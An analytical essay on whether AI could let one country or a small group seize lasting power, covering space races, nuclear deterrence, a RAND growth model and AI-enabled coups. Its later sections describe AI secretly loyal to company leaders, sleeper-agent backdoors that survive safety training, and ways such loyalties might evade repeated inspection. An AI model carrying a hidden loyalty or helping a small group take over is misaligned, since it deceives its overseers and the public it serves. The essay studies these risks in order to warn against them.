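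It is less clear whether a race into space would turn a modest lead into dominance. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if its rivals understood what they stood to lose. But a podcast episode from Forethought (2025) lists several advantages of going first: scarce orbital slots, more attempts to learn from, better space robots, and the use of material already in space instead of material launched from Earth.

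Material from space could matter most, because factories that used it to build more factories would no longer depend on supplies from Earth. Suppose two countries each launch one such factory, and each country's factories double in number every year until together they have used up all the material within reach. If one country starts five years earlier, it ends up with 32 times as many factories as the other, or 97% of the total. If the factories double every five years instead, the same head start gives it 67%. So the race is close to winner-take-all if the head start lasts for several doublings, unless the latecomer can send many more factories at once or use force.

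A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings, so even at one doubling a year the rivals would have decades to bargain or fight. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but no international agency enforces it. Forethought's podcast suggests that the prospect of such a race could shape a deal between the United States and China even if the race never happens.

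A country may not need outer space to dominate all others. In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Davidson guesses that there is enough room for growth on Earth to give the leader a decisive advantage. Space would then matter mainly for making that advantage permanent.

### Nuclear weapons

A much richer country may still be unable to conquer a poor one. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country's ability to defend itself depended on the size of its army, and therefore on its economy and allies. Now the ability to destroy a few of the invader's cities may be enough. Fearon concludes that even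 massive economic growth would not help a country take territory from a nuclear-armed rival. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by risking nuclear war, and a government fighting for its survival may outbid a much stronger opponent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, believes that superintelligence would remove this protection. In 2024 essays quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he writes that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, and that the leader's military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. He expects better sensors to find the enemy's weapons, billions of tiny drones to disable them, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Goldstein and Salib point out that the winner could then demand tribute or annex territory,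 but they are unsure whether nuclear arsenals are that vulnerable.

The attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons before the rival could fire them, or stop nearly all of the missiles in flight. Fearon doubts that any AI could be confident of success. The attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the attack. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, independently of the others, its chance of destroying them all would be 0.99^200, or 13%. With a 99.9% chance for each launcher, that would rise to 82%, still leaving an 18% risk that at least one survives.

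*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a country must stand to gain before a first strike is worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the cost of mounting it. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the gain must exceed 1,020 when the chance of success is 50%, 122 when it is 90%, and only 20 when it is 99%. An attacker that becomes more confident of success may therefore no longer be deterred, even though retaliation would do as much damage as before. The paper argues that a race for AI lacks this restraint because the loser could not strike back. But this is an assumption of its model, and it holds only if the leader's AI can overcome the difficulties that Fearon describes.

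Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks the country leading in AI might be able to dominate all others by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites could find submarines by their wakes, and underwater drones could then follow them. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order it. Most importantly, AI could make missile defence cheaper relative to attack. Missile defence is hopeless if an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million. But if AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles get no cheaper, the attacker can afford to shoot down whatever survives its first strike.

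Pimpale's figures don't quite support this. He expects AI to cut military costs about tenfold, but his example needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up 50–70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- to threefold, so most of a tenfold cut would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing.

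The threatened country could also respond. Fearon suggests using decoys, cutting weapons systems off from outside networks, and hiding warheads on the seabed or even inside the enemy's territory. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences. But new weapons can take many years to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and planned to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly sped up the leader's technology, the defender's new submarines might be out of date before they were finished. The leader would also face delays, since it would need a fleet of drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

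In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough for one country to dominate the others. The most advanced AI might be able to defeat a country that had only today's models, but not one whose AI was slightly worse. The leader might need AI at capability level 30 while its rivals were at level 15. Rivals could prevent such a gap by stealing models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' cybersecurity at two or three on a five-level scale, well short of the level needed to keep out a determined state. An intelligence explosion might create the gap anyway, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no country would have the advantage. They don't regard any of these points as conclusive.

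### Attacking the leader first

Davidson's argument leaves out military intervention, and Kokotajlo's holds only if there is none. But a country that expected a rival to outgrow or disarm it would have a strong reason to act first. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains why, using a theory Fearon published in 1995. Two countries can usually both do better by making a deal than by fighting, but they may fight if one can't be sure the other will keep the deal later. A country on the verge of superintelligence can promise to leave everyone alone, but nobody can enforce that promise once the country is much stronger.

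Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to use this threat to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's work on AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals could start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every major power can do this to the others, none of them gains by racing ahead. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM threatens the project itself, so a state can carry out the threat without destroying cities.

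Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that MAIM might work for a while but could not hold indefinitely. Sabotage can damage a data centre, but as algorithms and chips improve, developers may eventually be able to go beyond the current frontier without a large one. AI may also become so good at fixing security flaws that cyberattacks stop working, which would leave only missiles. A government might also fire on a rival that it wrongly suspected of hiding an advanced project. And MAIM works only if every major power believes that the others would really attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM against its critics, but they too think that it needs the right stabilising measures.

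Governments might not attack at all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and his co-authors think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Even unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis, and one could easily begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

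Rivals can act only if they notice the danger in time. A country that tried to outgrow the rest of the world would have to spend years building factories and power stations in full view. A lead in software could grow within months inside a few data centres, where outsiders would see very little of it. But software alone can't destroy submarines, and rivals could see the leader launching satellites and interceptors. A cyberattack that shut down a rival's nuclear command system would need much less hardware and give less warning. Fearon thinks its effects would be temporary, so the attacker would then have to strike the weapons themselves or overthrow the government.

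## What turns a head start into permanent economic dominance in a formal model?

Davidson's growth formula leaves out copying and hardware. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) includes both in a RAND model of two rival economies to find out when a lead in AI fades and when it keeps growing.

A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer catch up. The term is modelled on Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage but concerns only income, so the leader need not be able to coerce anyone, or want to. Whether a lead is decisive depends on whether the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's keeps growing, so a 5% lead may be decisive if it is growing, even though a twofold lead that is shrinking is not.

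A follower with good models can still fall behind the leader in income. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the example of DeepSeek, which appeared to match the best American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. That narrowed the gap in model quality, but it did not give China more data centres or increase the number of Chinese companies using AI.

### The gaps between two economies

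The model tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower. Technology is how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI. Deployment is how much AI labour the economy uses. Hardware is the chips, data centres and electricity that run the AI, and capital is all other machinery and buildings. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

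Together, the gaps determine how much more the leader earns per person:

income gap = α × capital gap + (1 − α) × (technology gap + deployment gap)

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps are both 0.5 and the two countries have equal capital. The income gap is then 0.7, so the leader earns twice as much. Higher productivity also attracts investment. In the model's fast version, the leader's capital grows at once to match its productivity, the income gap becomes 1, and the leader earns 2.7 times as much. In the slow version, this takes many years.

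The other three gaps change as follows:

yearly change in technology gap = φ + λ₁ × technology gap + β × usable deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ξ + ρ × technology gap + λ₂ × deployment gap − τ × excess deployment

yearly change in hardware gap = ψ + μ × income gap + λ₃ × hardware gap

Excess deployment is the amount by which the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, or zero if it doesn't. The usable deployment gap is the smaller of those two gaps, because a country learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run.

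| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λ₁ | Whether a technology gap shrinks (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | How fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
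| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The range for λ₂ comes from the spread of smartphones, and the range for λ₃ comes from how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. Nobody has measured β or ρ for AI that can replace human workers, so Sytsma lets them vary from no effect to a very strong one.

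### Three ways for a lead to grow

The simplest way for a head start to become permanent is for the technology gap to widen on its own. This happens if λ₁ is positive, as it might be in an intelligence explosion. At 0.5, the gap doubles every 17 months even if nothing else widens it. At −0.30, it halves every 2.3 years. λ₁ combines the leader's self-improvement with the follower's copying, so AI could speed up its own development without making λ₁ positive if rivals copied it quickly enough.

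A lead can also grow through what Sytsma calls a development flywheel. Companies that use a lot of AI learn how to improve it, and better AI persuades more companies to use it. When hardware is plentiful and investment is fast, the gaps shrink only if both of these conditions hold:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁ × λ₂ > β × ρ

The product β × ρ is the strength of the feedback loop between technology and deployment. For the two gaps to close, this loop has to be weaker than their combined tendency to fade.

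One of the paper's illustrative scenarios, a "scaling wall", sets λ₁ and λ₂ at −0.25, β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1. Both conditions hold, because λ₁ + λ₂ is −0.5 and λ₁λ₂ (0.0625) is greater than βρ (0.005). If both gaps start at 0.1, the technology gap initially shrinks at a rate of 0.02 a year and the deployment gap at 0.015. In the long run, both gaps halve about every four years.

The flywheel scenario sets λ₁ and λ₂ at −0.2, and β and ρ at 0.9. The sum λ₁ + λ₂ is still negative, but the second condition fails because λ₁λ₂ (0.04) is less than βρ (0.81). Gaps of 0.1 grow at an initial rate of 0.07 a year and double about once a year, even though either gap would shrink if the other were zero.

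The third source of growth is a loop from income to hardware. The leader spends its extra income on data centres, which let it run more AI, learn more and earn more. This loop takes over when hardware is too scarce for the leader to deploy as much AI as it wants. With fast investment, the conditions for the gaps to shrink become

λ₁ + λ₃ + μ < 0 and λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ) > β × μ

Scarce hardware can shrink a lead that would otherwise grow. In another of the paper's scenarios, all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The gaps would grow with plentiful hardware, because 0.0225 is less than 0.08. With scarce hardware they shrink, because 0.015 is greater than 0.01, although they take about 32 years to halve. In the flywheel scenario, where λ₃ is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, the gaps still grow when hardware is scarce, but they double every four and a half years instead of every year.

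When hardware is plentiful, the follower still falls behind even if investment is slow. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap, but the technology and deployment gaps keep widening in the meantime.

### The simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing every parameter at random from its range. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded. An outcome counted as extreme if the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that from a level start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years.

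| Head start | Investment | Gap shrinks | Gap grows but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
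| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The length of the head start barely affects how often the gap shrinks, because in these equations whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on the parameters, not on its size. A longer head start mainly gets the leader to the 100-fold mark sooner. If the gap doubles every two years, a gap that starts eight times as large reaches that mark six years earlier.

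These head starts are bigger than they sound. At the average setting of 0.5, a two-year head start creates gaps of 1 in both technology and deployment before any feedback. With fast investment, the leader already earns about seven times as much per person as the follower. A three-month head start at the same rate would make that about 1.3 times as much.

The runs in which the gap grows but stays below 100-fold end with an average income ratio of only 1.3, which means that after 20 years the follower still earns about three-quarters as much per person as the leader. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because in the model the gap will keep growing. But a follower that close has many years to change its policies. Very few runs end between these small gaps and the 100-fold mark. Lowering the mark to 50-fold adds only about one percentage point to the share of extreme outcomes.

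Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold mark, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 reached it mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and two through the flywheel alone. The median time to the mark was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's summary.

The 96% figure overstates the role of an intelligence explosion because it counts every extreme run with λ₁ above zero. With λ₁ at 0.01, a technology gap would take 69 years to double on its own, so if such a run reached 100-fold, the other loops must have caused nearly all of the increase.

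### Why the percentages are not probabilities

The percentages in the table depend heavily on the range chosen for λ₁, so they don't mean that a lead in AI has about a 50% chance of turning into a 100-fold income gap. The simulations draw λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes 62.5% of the draws positive. Whenever λ₁ is positive, the stability conditions fail whatever the other parameters are. The choice of range alone therefore guarantees that at least that share of the runs diverge.

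About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and roughly 78% of those reached the 100-fold mark, compared with only about 5% of the others. Someone who accepts the rest of the model and thinks there is a 10% chance that technology will reinforce itself in this way should put the chance of an extreme outcome at about 13%. That rises to about 70% for someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of such reinforcement. The simulations can't show which of them is right, because the chance of reinforcement is one of their inputs.

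The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on a questionable calculation. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that software efficiency doubles every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He then assumes that automating AI research makes the leader four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5.

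However, that number is how much the leader would add to the technology gap each year, while λ₁ multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1. Suppose the leader's technology starts 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If the gap grows by 0.5 a year, the leader's technology is 33 times as good after five years. If the gap grows by 50% a year, compounded continuously, it is about 195,000 times as good. The calculation supports the slower path, which should enter the model as a long-lasting φ rather than a large λ₁.

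The lower limit may assume that copying is slower than it really is. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses data from LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the best model and the tenth-best shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. At the fastest rate in RAND's range, a gap would have shrunk by 48% over the same period. Developers also improved more where they were further behind, by an extra 4.8 points for every additional 10 points between them and the best rival. However, votes on chatbot answers are a poor measure of productivity, and the tenth-best model may come from the same company as the best. The figures also describe a period in which people still did much of the research.

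Copying is much faster in Gan's scenario, where a follower that does no research still closes half of the gap with a paused leader in six and a half months. That number is also an assumption. But Gan separates copying from research, whereas with a single λ₁, a government that stopped leaks would look the same as a laboratory that automated its research.

There is also some evidence about the flywheel, which depends on users moving to the better model. Raman and colleagues found that the number of developers with a substantial share of use on OpenRouter, adjusted for their unequal size, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. In an interview for *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), Harvard economist Jason Furman suggests that fewer and fewer users may need the very best model, though it matters for cybersecurity and espionage, where the second best may not work at all. If he is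 right, ρ is small in most of the economy and the flywheel is weak, although the leader could still have a large military advantage.

The flywheel would be much stronger in these simulations if hardware were never scarce. For the ranges in the table, β × ρ exceeds λ₁ × λ₂ in about 86% of the draws with a negative λ₁. Without hardware scarcity, only about 5% of all runs would converge, compared with the about 21% that did, so most of the convergence seems to come from scarce hardware and not from copying alone.

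The reinvestment loop is the hardest to compare with real figures. Sytsma bases μ on countries devoting between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year to AI infrastructure. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, which is about 2% of American GDP. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned $53 billion over three years. These totals show what richer companies can spend, but they don't show μ, which measures how much faster a country's hardware grows than its rival's because its income is higher.

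### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested two responses the follower could make once the leader earned five times as much. "Full-stack denial" cuts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supplies it needs for more data centres. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Each response changes several parameters at once. At medium strength, denial lowers β and μ by 20%, λ₁ by 0.04 and λ₃ by 0.02, and raises τ by 40%. The strong version's changes are one and a half times as large, and the weak version's are half as large.

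| Response at a fivefold gap | Extreme outcomes prevented, self-reinforcing technology | Extreme outcomes prevented, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent an extreme outcome, it delayed that outcome by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. The results without self-reinforcing technology come from only about 80 runs.

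Denial may do badly against an intelligence explosion mainly because the assumed cut to λ₁ is small, at 0.06 even in the strong version. If λ₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, that cut makes it negative in 12% of cases, which is close to the 11.5% of extreme outcomes that strong denial prevented. The corresponding figures are 8% and 6.2% for medium denial, and 4% and 3.0% for weak denial. The match is partly luck, since runs with a low λ₁ are less likely to reach 100-fold in the first place. Still, a policy that cut λ₁ by 0.3 would probably look far more effective, and the model doesn't show how large a cut real export controls would achieve.

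Sytsma concludes in the summary that weak early action works better than strong late action. This fits fairly well with the runs that include self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of extreme outcomes if it starts early enough. It fits less well with the other runs, where strong denial at a fivefold gap is three times as successful as weak denial, and starting it even earlier makes little difference.

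The equations also don't make a large gap harder to reverse than a small one. Once the head start has faded, multiplying all the gaps by ten just makes everything that follows ten times as large. Late action fails more often in the model because the leader is already closer to the 100-fold mark. In reality, a late response could be much harder because a follower with a fifth of the leader's income has less to spend and fewer allies, but the model leaves this out.

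It's also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. The United States and its allies are ahead and control most of the chokepoints in the chip supply chain, so strong denial is much more realistic for today's leader than for today's follower. If the follower could use it, a 93% success rate would mean that most of the leads without self-reinforcing technology were not yet decisive at a fivefold gap, since a decisive lead is by definition one the follower can't undo.

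### What the model leaves out

The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so a country can always raise output by adding AI workers. Each one may be up to 16 times as productive as a person, partly because it can work 168 hours a week instead of 40. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption of perfect substitution. If *A* is the amount of AI labour per human worker, a 1% increase in *A* raises total effective labour by

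*A*^ε ÷ (1 + *A*^ε) per cent

where ε is 1 for perfect substitutes and lower when people and AI are less interchangeable. With *A* at 100, the increase is 0.99% if ε is 1 and 0.91% if ε is 0.5. Moderately imperfect substitution therefore slows the leader down only a little. But if some essential work can't be done without people, ε is negative. At −0.5, the same 1% of extra AI raises effective labour by just 0.09%, and the benefit keeps falling as the country adds more. A lead in deployment would then soon stop producing much extra income.

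The model has only two blocs, with no alliances or trade in goods, so no third country can sell the follower chips, lend it money or join it against the leader. The follower never sabotages or attacks the leader. The model also assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want.

Income per person is also an incomplete measure of dominance. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if Americans earned 100 times as much per person, their economy would be about 25 times the size of China's, which is still an overwhelming lead. But in the milder diverging runs, where the ratio averages 1.3, China would have a much larger economy than the United States.

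The parameters also stay constant for 20 years, which matters most when technology reinforces itself. Suppose the leader's technology is 1% better and the gap doubles every two years on a log scale. After 20 years, it's more than 25,000 times as good. If the feedback stops after ten years because the easy improvements have run out, the leader's technology is only about 1.4 times as good, and copying can start to close the gap. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the model would settle at a very large but finite gap. The leader might still be 100 times as rich, but the gap would stop growing.

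## Could one person or a small group take control?

RAND's model treats each country as a single actor, so it doesn't address who would hold power inside the winning country. Until now, nobody has been able to hold power alone. A president who wants to jail the opposition needs police officers to make the arrests, judges to approve them and soldiers to control the crowds, and any of them can refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, some legislators climbed the fence to get in, and within three hours the Assembly had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to protesters and part to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

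The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors use the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. In a democracy they are a large share of the voters, and in a dictatorship they may be a few dozen generals, ministers and security chiefs. These insiders are also the greatest danger to a dictator. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

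Anyone planning a coup depends on other people too. Most officers want to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. A small force can therefore win if everyone else believes it has already won. But the plotters have to tell some people about the plan beforehand, and any of them may report it.

AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove much of this dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests reliably only because they needed people to take part. On this view, a ruler could escape the need for consent without planning a coup, because competition would push governments and companies to replace people anyway. Whoever gave the machines their orders would end up with the power those people used to have.

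### Machines that obey one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI that surpasses the best human experts could help a few people seize a country, including an established democracy. The most direct danger is an AI workforce loyal to whoever runs the institution.

This loyalty could come about without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but not taught which comes first, so they will carry out some illegal orders. In another, an AI company builds an AI engineer that follows any legal instruction. Some of the staff want ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity. In a third, a popular president replaces officials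 with AI that puts presidential orders first, some officials resign in protest, and the courts let the president go ahead.

Robots that could fully replace soldiers don't exist yet. If engineers build them, cost may not be much of an obstacle. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs $18 an hour to run, including the purchase price spread over its life, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A million robots working around the clock would cost about $158 billion a year at $18 an hour and less than $9 billion at $1. A coup might need far fewer robots, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

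Dictators would gain even more than elected leaders from an obedient workforce. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes the trade-off they face between loyalty and competence. A general who can win a war can also stage a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal but mediocre people, and their governments perform badly. AI could watch these subordinates or replace them. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments disliked it so much that they began to roll it back in 2019. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters are generated by AI, and sees it as an advantage that nobody can arrest them. Such presenters also can't protest, as one Russian television employee did in 2022 by walking onto the evening news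 with an anti-war sign.

Gunitsky thinks the plan will backfire because a ruler who automates the state comes to depend on the engineers who maintain it. The engineers can decide which warnings reach the ruler, and their work is too technical for the ruler to check. The Russian government already treats such people as hard to replace. When IT specialists began to leave in 2022, it offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from military service. Most autocracies can't build the best AI and would have to rent it from abroad. The United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to take over half of its federal government's operations within two years, but two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will run its largest AI data centre.

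This is a good objection as long as AI needs human engineers. But if AI can take over AI research, it can probably maintain a surveillance system too. Even before then, a ruler who needs 50 engineers has fewer people to reward and watch than one who needs 500,000 soldiers, although 50 people who know each other could conspire more easily.

Other writers doubt that better surveillance gives rulers as much control as they hope. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that a regime still needs people to act on what it sees, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) adds that any system for predicting threats needs a threshold for raising the alarm. Suppose 10,000 of a country's 100 million adults are plotting against the government. Software that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would pick out 9,900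 plotters and about a million innocent people. Arresting innocent people makes the government more enemies, but a stricter setting that wrongly flags only 10,000 people might miss half of the plotters.

Both objections apply more to today's AI than to the kind Forethought has in mind. Robot police would not shirk, more capable software would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, and a ruler who no longer needed people's labour could worry less about angering them.

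### Secret loyalties

A head of state can openly demand that the army's AI follow presidential orders. The chief executive of an AI company has no such authority, but might be able to build AI that is secretly loyal to the company's leadership. Such a system would behave lawfully in tests and daily use while still serving those leaders. Forethought considers company leaders the most likely to create secret loyalties, especially once AI has replaced most of their staff. An obedient AI engineer would not refuse to help or go to the press, as a human might. If the secretly loyal AI then designed its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and a government might eventually buy one to run military equipment.

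The evidence that an AI could hide a loyalty comes from "sleeper agents", experimental models that researchers trained to hide a behaviour until a particular cue appeared. In a 2024 experiment, standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was a simple response to a simple cue. Nobody has shown that an AI can keep a complicated political loyalty hidden for years while working on many different tasks.

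A secret loyalty also has to survive every round of inspection. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding it in each generation of models, it would have only an 11% chance of going undetected for ten generations. That calculation assumes the inspections are independent. If the company's AI is far more capable than the inspectors' tools, the same way of hiding the loyalty may work every time, and ten inspections would then be little better than one.

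### Exclusive access

A few executives or officials could also gain an advantage by keeping the strongest AI to themselves. Forethought calculates that by 2030, a leading company might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level AI. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. These figures assume that AI will need no more computation than a human brain for the same work, and that assumption could be wrong by a large factor. But even a thousandth of the lower figure would be five million expert workers, more than any government has for planning, propaganda, legal strategy or weapons research.

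A private workforce of this size would make the other two dangers worse. It could help a president work out which officials to replace first, or help a company's leadership hide a loyalty from auditors. It could also help someone gain power without violence, by finding gaps in a constitution and running a better campaign than anyone else.

Competition between AI companies could make a takeover harder, but it wouldn't rule one out. Several companies are now within months of one another, so if one misused its systems, the others could help the government detect the misuse and defend against it. Forethought considers the danger much greater when one project is far ahead, but still serious when several are equal. A competitor's AI helps against a coup only if it is already working in the places that matter, such as the army's networks. If the army bought all its robots from one supplier, four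 other companies with equally good models could do little to stop a coup that used those robots. Competition also wouldn't protect a country against a president with lawful authority over all the companies.

### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous piece in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. If there is a 60% chance of both, this scenario contributes about 14 percentage points to the overall risk of such an outcome. Any risk of a human takeover if alignment fails would add to that figure.

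Controlling the future requires much more than staging a coup. The group would have to control the best AI and its own country, that country would have to dominate all others, and the group would have to stay in charge. Forethought thinks each step could lead to the next. A coup in the country with the best AI might give the coup's leaders effective control of the world, and AI could go on pursuing their goals indefinitely.

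Most of the 23% comes from scenarios that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler has already subdued the courts, the press and the opposition, so no coup is necessary. The country has to win the AI race, and the ruler has to avoid being overthrown by insiders, which gets easier as AI replaces them. The main obstacle is winning the race, since China, the only autocracy close to the frontier, has far fewer chips than the United States.

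In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. The company may have superhuman AI, which the president lacks, but it has no soldiers and no legal authority over anyone except its own staff. The president commands the army and can call off prosecutors and regulators. The two would have to trust each other, though, because whichever of them controlled the AI at the end could discard the other.

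Scenarios that involve only the leaders of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. According to nonplus, this is mainly because a company has to overcome its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

These numbers can't be based on how often such takeovers have happened, because no small group has ever controlled the world. To produce them, nonplus combined overall gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs are also gut estimates, only about more specific questions. Such a model can expose inconsistent beliefs, but it adds no new observations. It can also turn small disagreements about each step into large ones about the result. If a takeover needed four steps and each had a 70% chance of success, the overall chance would be 24%. At 60% per step it would be 13%, and at 80% it would be 41%. Nobody can tell 60%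 from 80% for events like these, and nonplus acknowledges that the ranges are wide.

Breaking a takeover into steps can also make it look less likely than it is. A group that has captured a government without resistance has shown that it is skilful or that its opponents are weak, so it is more likely to pass the next step than an outsider would have guessed at the start. The cut-off of 25 people excludes takeovers that would leave everyone else just as powerless, such as a ruling committee of 30 taking over the world.

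The ranking of the scenarios is more convincing than the total because it follows from the easily checked fact that heads of government already command armed forces and company executives don't.

### Could a company overpower its own government?

Cotra thinks a company might take control. She argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from other AI that looks for software flaws, commits fraud or flies drones, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's AI became vastly better than any other, nothing else would be good enough to defend against it, and the army and police would have to rely on that company. If that AI were loyal to the chief executive, Cotra says, the result would be like a government run by foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

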